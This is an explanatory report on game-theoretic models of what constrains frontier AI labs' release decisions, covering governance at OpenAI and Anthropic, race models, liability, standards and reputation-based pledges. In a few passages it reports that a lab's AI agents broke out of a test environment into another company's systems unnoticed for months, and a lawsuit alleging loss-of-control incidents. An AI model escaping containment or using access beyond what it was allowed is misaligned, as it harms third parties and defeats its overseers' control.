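# Formal models of what constrains an AI lab that controls its own release decisions

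## Who decides on a release, and what can hold the decision back

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are two of the best known. Each new model requires a release decision, the choice of whether, when and to whom to make it available. A release earns money and wins customers, but it may also give strangers a dangerous tool, such as a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems. For the most part, the lab's leadership (the chief executive and those who act with them) makes this decision rather than a public authority, under rules that the lab itself has published.

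Economists and game theorists have long studied what makes a firm follow its own rules when doing so becomes expensive. Their models cover rivals, reputation, regulators, public campaigns, boards and staff. A few were built for AI labs and others for ordinary companies, and applying either kind requires some knowledge of how a lab makes release decisions.

A safety framework is a lab's published rules on what tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI policy research centre. Most frameworks are self-regulation, meaning that labs adopt limits no law requires. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, calls these voluntary commitments the operative governance mechanism for the most capable AI systems. That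 was a fair description in April 2026, but the US government has since begun to intervene in some releases.

### How a model gets a yes or a no

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), staff first run automated tests on a new model. Each test has a score, set in advance, that signals a possible danger. OpenAI tracks three dangers (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself) and sets "High" and "Critical" capability thresholds for them. A model with High capability significantly widens an existing route to severe harm, while one with Critical capability opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent.

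The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, which can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper tests. If it has, staff write a second report on the safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests or limiting who gets access. The group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model at the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical threshold also needs them during development.

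The group then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, makes the go/no-go decision and accepts whatever risk remains. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. It can decide without the group, which OpenAI says does not have the ability to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board itself can reverse a decision or order a different course. But the process doesn't require the board's consent, so a release goes ahead unless the board steps in. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to satisfy Californian and European law, refers readers to the same arrangement.

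Anthropic has followed a similar procedure. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a commentary on the October 2024 version, describes a report on the model's capabilities that went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the person designated as responsible for the policy. According to Anthropic, since April 2026 the trust that helps choose the company's board can also request outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

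Outside testers have even less power. OpenAI's 2025 framework provides for independent tests only "if we deem" that a release warrants them. The company went further in November 2026, when it signed agreements with four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the agreements as giving them deep access to models and systems inside the lab. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for confidential material to be redacted, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access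 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

None of the four can block a release. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Can Say No?* that at most labs an outsider "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything".

### Who writes the rules and who marks the work

The lab also judges whether it has kept its own rules. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and reported several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic concluded that the lapses posed minimal risk and lengthened the interval between tests to six months. The three-day delay was trivial, the reason for the longer interval (rushed tests are worse) was sensible, and Anthropic disclosed all of this unprompted, but it was still judging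 its own lapses and changing its own deadline.

Labs routinely amend their safety policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached its ninth version in July 2026, less than three years after the first. A rewrite that February withdrew the promise to hold Anthropic's own models to an acceptable level of risk whatever other developers did. At OpenAI, leadership decides on changes to the Preparedness Framework after the advisory group makes a recommendation, as it does for releases. OpenAI has also stated in advance that it may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that it says so publicly, and that it stays more protective than the rival. OpenAI judges whether it has met those conditions.

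Law has limited labs' control over their releases less than one might expect. OpenAI complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act by publishing a framework it wrote itself. Its legal department oversees updates to the framework. Material updates go to the board committee "for oversight", and the company publishes a note of the changes within 30 days. The framework classifies any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as severe. It does not set a maximum acceptable probability for such an incident, so the company judges what is low enough.

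The lab controls both the risk assessment and the people who carry it out. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. In either case, no one outside OpenAI had a vote on whether to keep the team.

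A lab's own process can still delay its models. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that it would slow the work until the right safeguards were in place, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company disclosed a two-week pause in part of its training in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and said its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. By November it was holding back a finished candidate, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay, as HuffPost Greece reported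 in *Anthropic* (2026).

These delays were costly, but leadership chose them and could have decided otherwise. OpenAI's delay came weeks after its own AI agents had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, when the whole industry was paying attention. Writing down the incentives helps show when labs would still hold back in quieter or more competitive times.

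### Six terms from game theory

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A *player* is anyone in a model who makes such a choice. When OpenAI and Anthropic each pick a launch date, for example, the leadership of each lab is a player. A *payoff* is the value a player puts on an outcome, counting money and everything else the player cares about. Launching a month before a rival might be worth 10 to one lab and 4 to the other.

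An *equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. If each of two labs would lose customers by waiting while the other released, then both releasing early is an equilibrium, even if each would prefer that they both wait. The heads of the largest labs described a similar position in September 2026, when, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount, they said publicly that the pace was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone.

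An *externality* is harm that falls on people outside the lab, so the lab leaves it out of its own calculation. If criminals use a new model to empty a bank's accounts, for example, the customers and the bank bear the loss. *Discounting* means counting a future gain or loss for less than a present one. If a lab's leaders take off 20 percent for each year of delay, they treat a fine of 100 due in two years as equal to a fine of 64 today. A *commitment problem* arises when a promise that was worth making stops being worth keeping, and others foresee this. For example, a lab promises to pause if its safeguards fall behind, but customers and rivals expect it to drop the promise once pausing would mean losing the market.

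### A rough condition for an early release

The following condition is a home-made simplification, not a published result. Leadership releases early, under weaker rules, when

**G > p × F + K**

Here G is leadership's private gain from releasing now under weaker rules instead of waiting and keeping the existing ones. The chance that somebody notices the breach is p, and F is the resulting penalty in fines, lawsuits or lost customers. K is the override cost, the money, time or standing that leadership or investors must give up to overrule or replace a body that can veto the release. G, F and K can be measured in any unit, as long as they share it.

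If G = 100, p = 0.5 and F = 150, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 150 = 75. This is less than the gain of 100, so leadership releases despite an even chance of losing 150. If a board can veto the release and overriding it would lose leadership another K = 40, the total expected loss rises to 115 and leadership waits. Any K above 25 would have been enough. Without a board, leadership would wait if the chance of being noticed were above two in three or the penalty were above 200, with the other values unchanged.

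Rivals raise G. If a competitor is about to launch and early release is now worth 120, the same board and expected penalty are no longer enough to stop it. Pledges, regulators and campaigners affect p and F. They are external constraints, meaning costs or limits that come from outside the lab. A pledge gives customers and journalists something to check a release against, while a regulator can inspect and fine. An inspector who catches nine breaches in ten raises the expected penalty to 135, which stops the release even without a board. Boards set K, an internal constraint. Staff are another internal constraint, because the lab can lose their effort, a cost the formula leaves out. If resignations and half-hearted work would cost the lab 30, adding that to the expected penalty of 75 gives 105, which is enough to make leadership wait at the original value of G.

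Nobody has measured these quantities for a real lab, though there are hints about their size. A lab that weakens its rules saves computing power, among other things, and OpenAI puts the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20 percent of the computing it monitors. Delay is also expensive for a company with large bills falling due. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. But Anthropic's share price was up 8 percent around the announcement that it would delay training. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that investors always punish caution.

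The chance of being noticed may be lower than outsiders assume. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic from their runaway agents in May 2026 but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. If the lab can miss this for two months, a regulator or journalist might miss it for longer. The penalty can be large once the facts are out, but lawsuits are slow. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the penalty of 150 comes after two years, leadership that discounts at 20 percent a year counts it as 96, and the expected penalty falls from 75 to 48. Adding the board's 40 gives a total of only 88, so the release goes ahead.

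On paper, OpenAI's advisory group adds almost nothing to K, because leadership may decide without it. The board adds more, although in 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive and he was back within days.

The condition does not include harm to outsiders. A release that inflicts an expected loss of 500 on the public goes ahead on the same terms as a harmless one, unless the harm affects F. The condition also has no separate term for conscience. Leaders who care about the harm have a smaller G, and outsiders would find it hard to distinguish them from leaders who fear a lawsuit. The Astra delays are consistent with either motive.

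The larger weakness is that the condition treats its terms as independent, when a change in one often changes another. A lab that amends its framework before the release breaches nothing, so p drops towards zero. Unless the public punishes the amendment itself, only K is left, and its value of 40 is below the gain of 100. A rival's reckless launch raises G and may also lower F, because customers and courts will find it harder to blame the second lab for doing what the first has done. If G rises to 120 and F falls to 75, the total against release is 37.5 + 40 = 77.5. The dependence can also favour restraint. Overruling a board attracts news coverage, so a leadership that does so may make it certain that everyone notices the breach. With p = 1 the total is 150 + 40 = 190, compared with 115 under the original numbers.

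## A lab racing a rival to release

Following safety rules takes time that a rival can use to get ahead, so even leaders who believe in their own safety framework may want to loosen it. In the condition G > p × F + K, G is the private gain from releasing now, and it rises as a rival gets closer to release. Models of racing show where that gain comes from and how large it can get.

Models of a release race start from the advantage of going first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes several sources of this advantage. Users' prompts and corrections help a lab improve its model, which attracts more users. A lab with a better model can use it to build the next one faster. Customers who have arranged their work around one product are slow to switch. Nobody knows how large the total advantage is, and the paper cites research suggesting that the benefit from users'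 data weakens when a model soon learns all it can from the data.

### When to release

In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, which Qi (2026) labels preliminary, two labs start work on a model at the same time and each decides when to release it. The longer a lab works, the better its model becomes, quickly at first and then slowly. A better model also does less harm to outsiders, but money that arrives later is worth less. The first lab to release takes a share α (alpha) of the market, between half and all of it, and the second lab gets the rest. If they release together, they split the market evenly.

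In Qi's worked example, quality after time t is q(t) = 1 − e^(−t), so it starts at 0 and approaches 1. Customers pay in proportion to quality, and labs discount at a rate of r = 0.1 per unit. The model has no natural unit of time, but if one unit is six months, that rate is close to 20 percent a year.

Take a lab with no rival first. Releasing at t is worth

V(t) = e^(−0.1t) × (1 − e^(−t))

The first factor is the discount and the second is quality. The lab should wait as long as quality is growing at a higher percentage rate than the discount rate. The two rates are equal when e^t = 11, which gives t = 2.40, or a little over 14 months. By then quality is 0.91 and the release is worth 0.715.

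Now add a rival, and suppose both labs have promised to wait until 2.40. Each expects half of 0.715, or 0.358. If α is 0.7, a lab that releases the day before gets 70 percent of the market instead, worth 0.50. The extra 0.14 is G. The rival can work this out too, so it plans to go a day earlier still, and the first lab a day before that. The undercutting stops only when going first is worth no more than going second. The second lab has nothing left to race for, so it waits until 2.40, finishes its model properly and earns (1 − α) × 0.715. The racing date is therefore the t at which

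α × V(t) = (1 − α) × 0.715

The table gives the answer for three sizes of first-mover advantage. Payoffs are fractions of what a lab would earn today if it alone sold a perfect model to the whole market.

| First lab's share (α) | First release | Quality at first release | Second release | Payoff to each lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 2.40 | 0.286 |
| 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 2.40 | 0.215 |
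| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 2.40 | 0.143 |
| Both wait | 2.40 | 0.91 | 2.40 | 0.358 |

At α = 0.8, the first model comes out after about five weeks instead of 14 months, when it is less than a fifth finished. Both labs, including the one that releases first, earn 40 percent of what they would have earned by waiting together. The prize for releasing first is so large that competing for it uses up most of its value.

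Qi's paper contradicts itself about what happens at the racing date. Lemma 1 shows that two labs can't both release on the same date before 2.40, because either would gain by releasing a moment sooner. Proposition 2, the main result, has both labs releasing together at the racing date. The arithmetic supports the lemma. If both release at 0.38 with α = 0.7, each gets 0.153, but either could have had 0.215 by letting the other release and waiting until 2.40. The standard reading comes from a 1985 paper by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole, whose method Qi adapts. One lab releases first and the other follows later, and both earn the same, so neither prefers one role over the other. The table and Qi's own equation for the racing date follow this reading.

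A planner who cared about outsiders would wait longer than either lab. Qi sets the harm from a release at (1 − q)², which is 0.46 for a model of quality 0.32 and under 0.01 for one of quality 0.91. For each release, the planner counts half the market's value, subtracts the harm and discounts the result. The best date is then 2.64, or 3.29 if harm counts ten times as heavily. In this example, the externality alone moves the release by only about a quarter of a unit, while the race moves the first release by two units.

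Qi puts the total value to society at −0.59 if the labs race and 0.71 if they release at the best date. The racing figure assumes that both labs release at 0.38. If one lab leads and the other follows, the total is about 0.06, so the loss from racing is roughly half what Qi reports, but still nearly all of the value the two models could have had.

### Does time make a model safer?

The assumption that matters most for AI labs is that waiting longer reduces harm. In labs' safety frameworks, however, a model crosses a danger threshold by becoming more capable. OpenAI slowed Astra because further development might have made it more dangerous. Qi's "quality" makes more sense as the state of the tests and safeguards around a model whose capability is already fixed, which improve with time and which a lab in a hurry skimps on.

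Choi and colleagues handle this better because information arrives over time in their setup. Two labs each have a model that may be unsafe. A lab can release in the first period, when the market finds out whether the model is safe, or run tests first and release in the second. A safe model earns 1 per period for a lab that has the whole market, and an unsafe one costs its maker a liability L. A lab that releases a safe model in the first period keeps a share k of the market when the other lab enters.

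Suppose tests catch every flaw, the two labs' models are either both safe or both unsafe, the chance that they are unsafe is 20 percent, L is 4.5, and the second period counts as much as the first. A lab that releases untested while its rival waits loses 0.1 on average in the first period (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4.5), and two labs that coordinated would both test first. But releasing early also brings a gain of 0.8 × (k − 0.5) in the second period. With k = 0.7 the gain is 0.16, which exceeds the loss, so each lab releases untested whatever the other does. With k = 0.6 the gain is 0.08, and a lab releases early only if it expects its rival to, because the two then share the first-period loss and bear 0.05 each. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out. With k = 0.55 the gain falls to 0.04 and both labs wait.

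When tests are poor, the same formal model can instead predict that too few labs release early, even when early release would serve their joint interest, because each lab would like its rival to go first and reveal whether this kind of AI model is dangerous. Competition therefore hurries releases only when the first-mover advantage is large. The problem gets worse the more alike the labs' AI models are, because a lab then expects that if its own model is safe, its rival's will be too.

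The evidence on timing is mixed. In November 2025 xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released frontier models within days of one another. Qi counts this as confirmation, but the result it confirms, Proposition 2, cannot be an equilibrium. On the standard reading, the model predicts one early release and one late one. The fear-of-missing-out case fits the cluster better, though labs that buy similar chips and watch the same news might release close together without racing. Qi also cites reports that OpenAI declared a "Code Red" the next month, after Google's Gemini 3 overtook ChatGPT on major benchmarks, and that employees who asked for more time before releases did not get it. The long delays to Astra in 2026 are evidence against a rush to release, but they came after a public scandal raised F, not because the race had eased.

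### Standards, delays and taxes

Qi then considers what a regulator could do about the race and finds that a minimum quality standard works best. If no lab may release until quality reaches 0.93, its level at the planner's release date, neither can release early to beat the other. Neither wants to wait longer either, because discounting by then outweighs further improvement, so both release at 2.64.

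Qi also claims that any weaker standard beats having none, as long as it binds. On the usual reading, this is false. Suppose the law requires a quality of 0.48, which a lab reaches at 0.65. At that point, going first is worth 0.31, sharing the market 0.224, and following later 0.215. Both labs therefore release simultaneously, and the public gets two half-finished models instead of the one poor model and one good model it would have had without the standard. Total value to society falls from 0.06 to −0.06. A standard improves on having none only if it is strict enough to make up for losing the lab that would have waited and released a better model.

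A lab also has to be able to measure the standard. Qi points out that the European Union has struggled to write the technical standards its AI Act depends on, and that a standard nobody can define may in practice act as a delay.

Qi claims that a mandatory waiting period makes models worse. Under this rule, a lab must announce that its model is ready, then wait for a fixed period while a regulator reviews it. Work on the model stops at the announcement. Labs still want to reach the market at the racing date, Qi argues, so they announce earlier. With α = 0.7 and a delay of 0.19, the first release still comes at 0.38, but quality is 0.17 instead of 0.32. Qi concludes that any delay leaves the public worse off than no rule.

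This result depends on the freeze. If the lab can keep working during the review, the model it releases is as good as the release date allows. A short waiting period then changes little, because labs give notice earlier and release when they would have anyway. A waiting period longer than a racing lab would take to release acts as a minimum development time and improves the model. Qi accepts that the result fails without the freeze, and presents it as one way a delay can go wrong, not as a case against waiting periods in general.

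Even with the freeze, Qi's algebra doesn't support the claim. The delay pushes back the leader's and the follower's income by the same amount, so it cancels out when a lab compares the two roles. Labs then announce at 0.38, the point at which they would have released without the delay. The model reaches the market later, at 0.57, with its quality unchanged.

A real review might not stop a lab from changing its model. Qi compares review with drug approval, where a company can't reformulate a drug while the regulator examines it, and with China, where generative AI services have had to pass a security assessment before launch since August 2023. Qi offers no evidence that Chinese models got worse as a result. A regulator could also let a lab improve its safeguards during review, which would be sensible because missing safeguards are the usual reason to hold a model back.

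A safety tax, the textbook answer to an externality, charges each lab an amount equal to the harm its release does, in proportion to its market share. Qi calculates that with α = 0.7, the tax moves the racing date from 0.38 to 0.78 and closes 54 percent of the gap in social value. The rest of the gap remains because the lab that releases first still gets 70 percent of the market. Liability has the same limit. Choi and colleagues calculate the share of the harm a firm should have to pay for, and find that it corrects the labs' joint incentive to release but not their incentive to release before each other.

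The liability needed is larger when the harm is a catastrophe that hits everyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers two players who each count only their own loss from ruin, D. They deploy too early, and may do so even when the expected result is negative for both. Liability raises the cost of deploying an unsafe system, but it prevents early deployment only if it reaches 2D, the players' combined loss. The paper also considers having the players share the prize, which lowers the reward for deploying first.

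### One lab slows down and the others don't

A safety framework also sets conditions for further training, so the speed of development matters as well as the date of release. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models three labs from the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for making models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the stakes of all three. Finishing a year ahead of a rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize against that rival by 2.5.

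When the labs race, each spends half its computing power on capability research. They cover the distance in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe along the way. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for all three, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6 percent. The rule is close to a halt, since it leaves 0.06 percent of computing power for capability research. Progress continues only because total computing power doubles every six months.

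The gap comes from what a lab gives up by waiting one more month. Let N be the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ the strength of the contest and π the prize's share of everything at stake. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers the cumulative hazard (the total danger added up over the period) by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

In Gan's figures, a racing lab gains from waiting a month only if the wait lowers the hazard by at least 3 × 0.25 percent plus 7.5 percent × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 percent. The first term is the ordinary cost of delaying profits, tripled because each lab bears only a third of the danger it creates by hurrying. The second is what the lab loses by falling behind its rivals. Under a common rule, no lab falls behind and the labs count all the danger, so a month's wait is worthwhile if it lowers the hazard by 0.25 percent.

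The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then sets the strength of competition so that racing labs choose that speed, so the finding is conditional. If labs would rationally go that fast despite that much danger, competition must be the main reason, and without it they would go far more slowly. When Gan starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The rule also maximises the labs' joint profit without counting the effects on customers or on victims outside the labs, so 69 months is not an estimate of the best pace for society.

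Gan's result on unilateral restraint applies most directly to a single lab's leadership. In Gan's model, if one of three labs adopts the common rule's research share and the other two remain unconstrained, those two cut their share from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe drops from 75 to 57 percent. That drop is 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. By Gan's formula for the contest, the restrained lab's chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about one in a hundred. Anthropic gave a similar reason in February 2026 for withdrawing its promise to hold back regardless of what others did.

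The same logic applies to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed on 29 September 2026. It commits them to internal controls, outside audits and oversight by a board committee, but it has no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, labs that signed would go as fast as before. Audits could still help if they led labs to do more safety research. If every lab spent 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 54 percent, though the labs would offset some of the gain by racing harder.

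The only other way Gan finds to end the race is for every lab to publish each advance in capability immediately, so that none can get ahead. Real publication is slower and less complete, and it also reaches rivals abroad. Labs that expect to compete repeatedly may be able to hold each other to a slower pace, but only if they can see what the others are doing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that rivals observe a lab's new capabilities only after a lag, so a lab can break an agreement to slow down before the others notice.

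### How many labs are in the race

In most of these models, adding labs makes the race worse. In Qi's, with α = 0.7, a third lab brings the first release forward from 0.38 to 0.17, because the losers must share the remaining 30 percent. In Gan's, the race takes 28 months with two labs and under 15 with four. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. When the same resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI arrives sooner and with a higher chance of disaster.

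Extra rivals speed up the field on balance, but they have opposing effects on each firm, as Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita (2026) explain in a seminar abstract for an earlier version of *Existential Risk and the AGI Race*. With more rivals, each firm has fewer resources and less effect on who wins, which weakens its urge to race. But each firm is also less likely to win, and its own recklessness can lead to disaster only if it wins, because only the winner's safety level decides whether disaster follows. Each firm therefore has less reason to be careful.

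When there are more than a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A made-up example shows how this can be rational. Suppose the winner's prize is 100, a disaster costs every firm 200, and the chance of disaster is 40 percent whoever wins. Winning is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, and watching a rival win is worth −80. So every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but would rather build it than let a rival do so. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn think this may be why some AI executives ask for regulation while spending billions on development, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work.

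The two models differ on what one cautious firm can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a company can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's model, rivals slow down a little when the prize is large relative to what a lab keeps if it loses, and speed up when it is small. Gan's baseline is exactly on the boundary between these cases, so rivals respond only to drastic restraint. Neither result has been checked against how labs respond to one another, and a lab's leaders could find support in these models for either keeping a pause or abandoning it.

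Qi and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues both conclude that a market with fewer labs may be safer, which is awkward for competition policy. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues add that giving each firm more resources can reduce the danger in a small field, since firms spend part of the money on safety, but increases it in a crowded one. Neither model covers the other dangers of leaving a powerful technology with two or three companies.

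### Warnings that rivals don't believe

The labs in these formal models all know, or at least agree on, how dangerous their AI systems are. Real labs learn this from their own private tests, and each has a reason to exaggerate the danger. If OpenAI announces that a new kind of model is alarmingly good at cyberattacks, Google's leadership has to judge whether this is a sincere warning or an attempt to make Google stop.

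*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes two labs that each have a private early-warning system. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence. Because each lab fears losing its place in the race, it waits for too high a level of risk before acting, so even a compelling warning doesn't lead to joint action. If a lab selects evidence to make a danger look worse, its rival has reason to distrust everything it shares. A warning is most persuasive when the rival can nearly verify it independently.

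A warning that rivals believe would lower G for every lab by making early release look less attractive. If rivals don't believe it, G falls only for the lab that issued it, which then pauses alone. Outside evaluators with access to several labs could make warnings easier to believe. OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four evaluators are a step in that direction, but reading a redacted report still falls short of verifying the evidence directly.

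### A lab that gives defenders a head start

In the models so far, a lab releases to everybody or to nobody, but a real lab can also choose who gets a new AI system first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models that choice for systems that are good at finding security flaws. The lab moves first and sets a period when only defenders, such as software companies, have the new system. A defender and an attacker then compete over the same flaws. The attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit, while the defender has to find it, write, test and ship a patch, and wait for users to install it.

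Giving the model to both sides at once barely helps the defender. Landolt and colleagues compared five models, from GPT-4o to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. As both sides moved up through these models together, attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 per week-long round, while the defender's losses hardly changed. Both sides work faster, but the attacker's path is shorter and patches still take about nine weeks to reach everyone. If the defender has Mythos Preview while the attacker has only the previous model, attacks fall to 0.26 per round and the defender's losses drop by more than a quarter.

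The lab then chooses how long to give defenders early access. For each of the four steps from one model to the next, Landolt and colleagues drew 150 sets of abilities from the range of uncertainty and solved the game each time. Early access for defenders was the best choice in 80 to 95 percent of draws. For Mythos Preview, the typical window was 12 weeks with one flaw and 24 weeks with two. Anthropic's Project Glasswing similarly gave selected partners early access to the model. Mozilla, one of the partners, used it to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser before the public release.

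The result depends on the lab's payoff, which the paper models as the defender's welfare minus a cost for each week that the lab holds the AI model back from the public. The lab therefore counts a loss to a hospital or a bank as fully as a loss of its own. If it ignored the defender's welfare, its payoff would be only a cost that grows with the delay, so its best choice would be to release immediately, whatever the abilities of attacker and defender. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that a lab that weighs its own costs may choose a shorter delay than society would want.

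Landolt and colleagues also chose the cost of delay rather than measuring it. They set it at a twentieth of the damage from one unhindered week of attacks on a single flaw, which is in the range where the length of the window is a real decision. Early access was still worthwhile at the other values they tried, though the window shrank as the cost rose. The abilities come from success rates estimated by five "experts", all of them GPT-5.1 playing different roles, after reading benchmark results. The finding that a gap between the two sides protects the defender seems more reliable than any particular number of weeks.

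The lab in their model has no competitors. A rival would make each week of the window cost the lab more, since customers who can't have one lab's model may buy the other's. In Qi's extension on staged release, a lab that opens its model to only part of the market captures only that part of its share, and the limited stage gets shorter as the advantage of going first grows. Early access may still cost a lab less than a full delay, because defenders are customers too. A bank that spends 12 weeks hunting for flaws with one lab's model is unlikely to switch to another's afterward.

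## A safety pledge that the lab can rewrite

In a release race, a lab's promise to wait means little unless something holds the lab to it. A safety framework contains many such promises, and the lab that wrote it can amend it the day before a release. The framework binds leadership only if breaking or rewriting it would hurt the lab more than keeping it. The most obvious harm is lost trust, which the lab will need in the future.

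### What trust is worth

Economists study this with repeated games, in which the same players meet again and again and can react to what the others did before. Suppose that being trusted is worth v to a lab each year, because banks and hospitals buy from it and governments leave it alone. Suppose also that trust never returns once the lab loses it. Let d be the discount factor, the value leadership puts today on one unit a year from now. Keeping the pledge is then worth

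v × d + v × d² + v × d³ + … = v × d / (1 − d)

Leadership keeps its pledge as long as the private gain G is no larger than this:

**G ≤ v × d / (1 − d)**

This is a textbook condition that applies to any firm with a reputation. With v = 10 and d = 0.9, the limit is 90, so the lab keeps its pledge at G = 60 and breaks it at G = 120. The condition matches the earlier one for an early release if lost trust is the penalty F, everybody notices the breach, and there is no board to overrule.

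The limit moves a good deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Largest G the pledge survives |
|---|---|
| None | 90 |
| Leadership takes 20 percent off each year instead of 10 | 40 |
| People forgive a breach after five years | 37 |
| A breach has an even chance of going unnoticed | 45 |
| The value of trust grows by 5 percent a year | 164 |

The last row is the most encouraging for safety frameworks, since AI labs are growing fast. But G grows too, and it peaks when a rival is about to launch or a model is unusually valuable, which is when the framework is most needed. Years of good behaviour at G = 60 are weak evidence of what leadership will do at G = 120.

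The value of trust also depends on whether anyone cares when a lab breaks its promises. Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that companies can withdraw from voluntary commitments whenever they like, with few repercussions unless governments and the public keep watching. Google, for example, promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and removed the promise in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics.

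### Why an expected retreat comes early

A lab can drop a pledge now because everyone expects it to do so later. Suppose G is 60 now, but everyone expects it to jump to 120 in three years because models will be worth more. Everyone can do the sum above, so they expect the lab to drop its pledge then. Trust will therefore last only three more years, and its value today is 9 + 8.1 + 7.3, or about 24. That is less than 60, so leadership drops the pledge immediately.

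Leadership may drop the pledge even if the gain G is below 24, the value of three years of trust. Suppose G is 20 until the jump. A year from now, only two years of trust will remain, worth 17, so leadership will drop the pledge then. Customers foresee this too, so keeping the pledge today would preserve only one year of trust, worth 9, and leadership drops it now. The pledge lasts the full three years only if G is 9 or less.

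Real customers don't reason this far ahead, and nobody knows when a framework will end. An uncertain date helps sustain the pledge, but only somewhat. If there is a constant chance each year that the pledge will be dropped, it survives G = 60 only while people put that chance below about 6 percent, so doubt about the pledge can be enough to end it.

Leaders who care about the public may also abandon a safety pledge. Qi recounts that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the company's withdrawal of its unconditional promise in February 2026 by saying that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on. On that view, the pledge no longer prevented the harm it was meant to prevent. Qi treats the episode as direct confirmation that pledges fail under competition, but a change of mind about the risks could also explain it.

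### Promising to wait if the others wait

Kaplan's argument suggests instead a pledge that depends on what rivals do. Qi adds a stage to the release race in which each lab announces a date before which it will not release. If the announcements are cheap talk, meaning that a lab can ignore its own without penalty, the first release still comes at 0.38. If rivals can observe a breach and it triggers a punishment, Qi finds that both labs can wait until 2.40, the date a lab without rivals would choose. Total value to society is then 0.70, compared with 0.71 at the best possible date and 0.11 under the safety tax.

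The result also requires each pledge to take effect only if the other lab makes the same one. In Qi's game, the labs announce their dates separately. If one lab binds itself to a release date of 2.40, its rival does better by promising nothing and releasing the day before, which earns it 0.50 instead of 0.358, so neither lab would want to bind itself.

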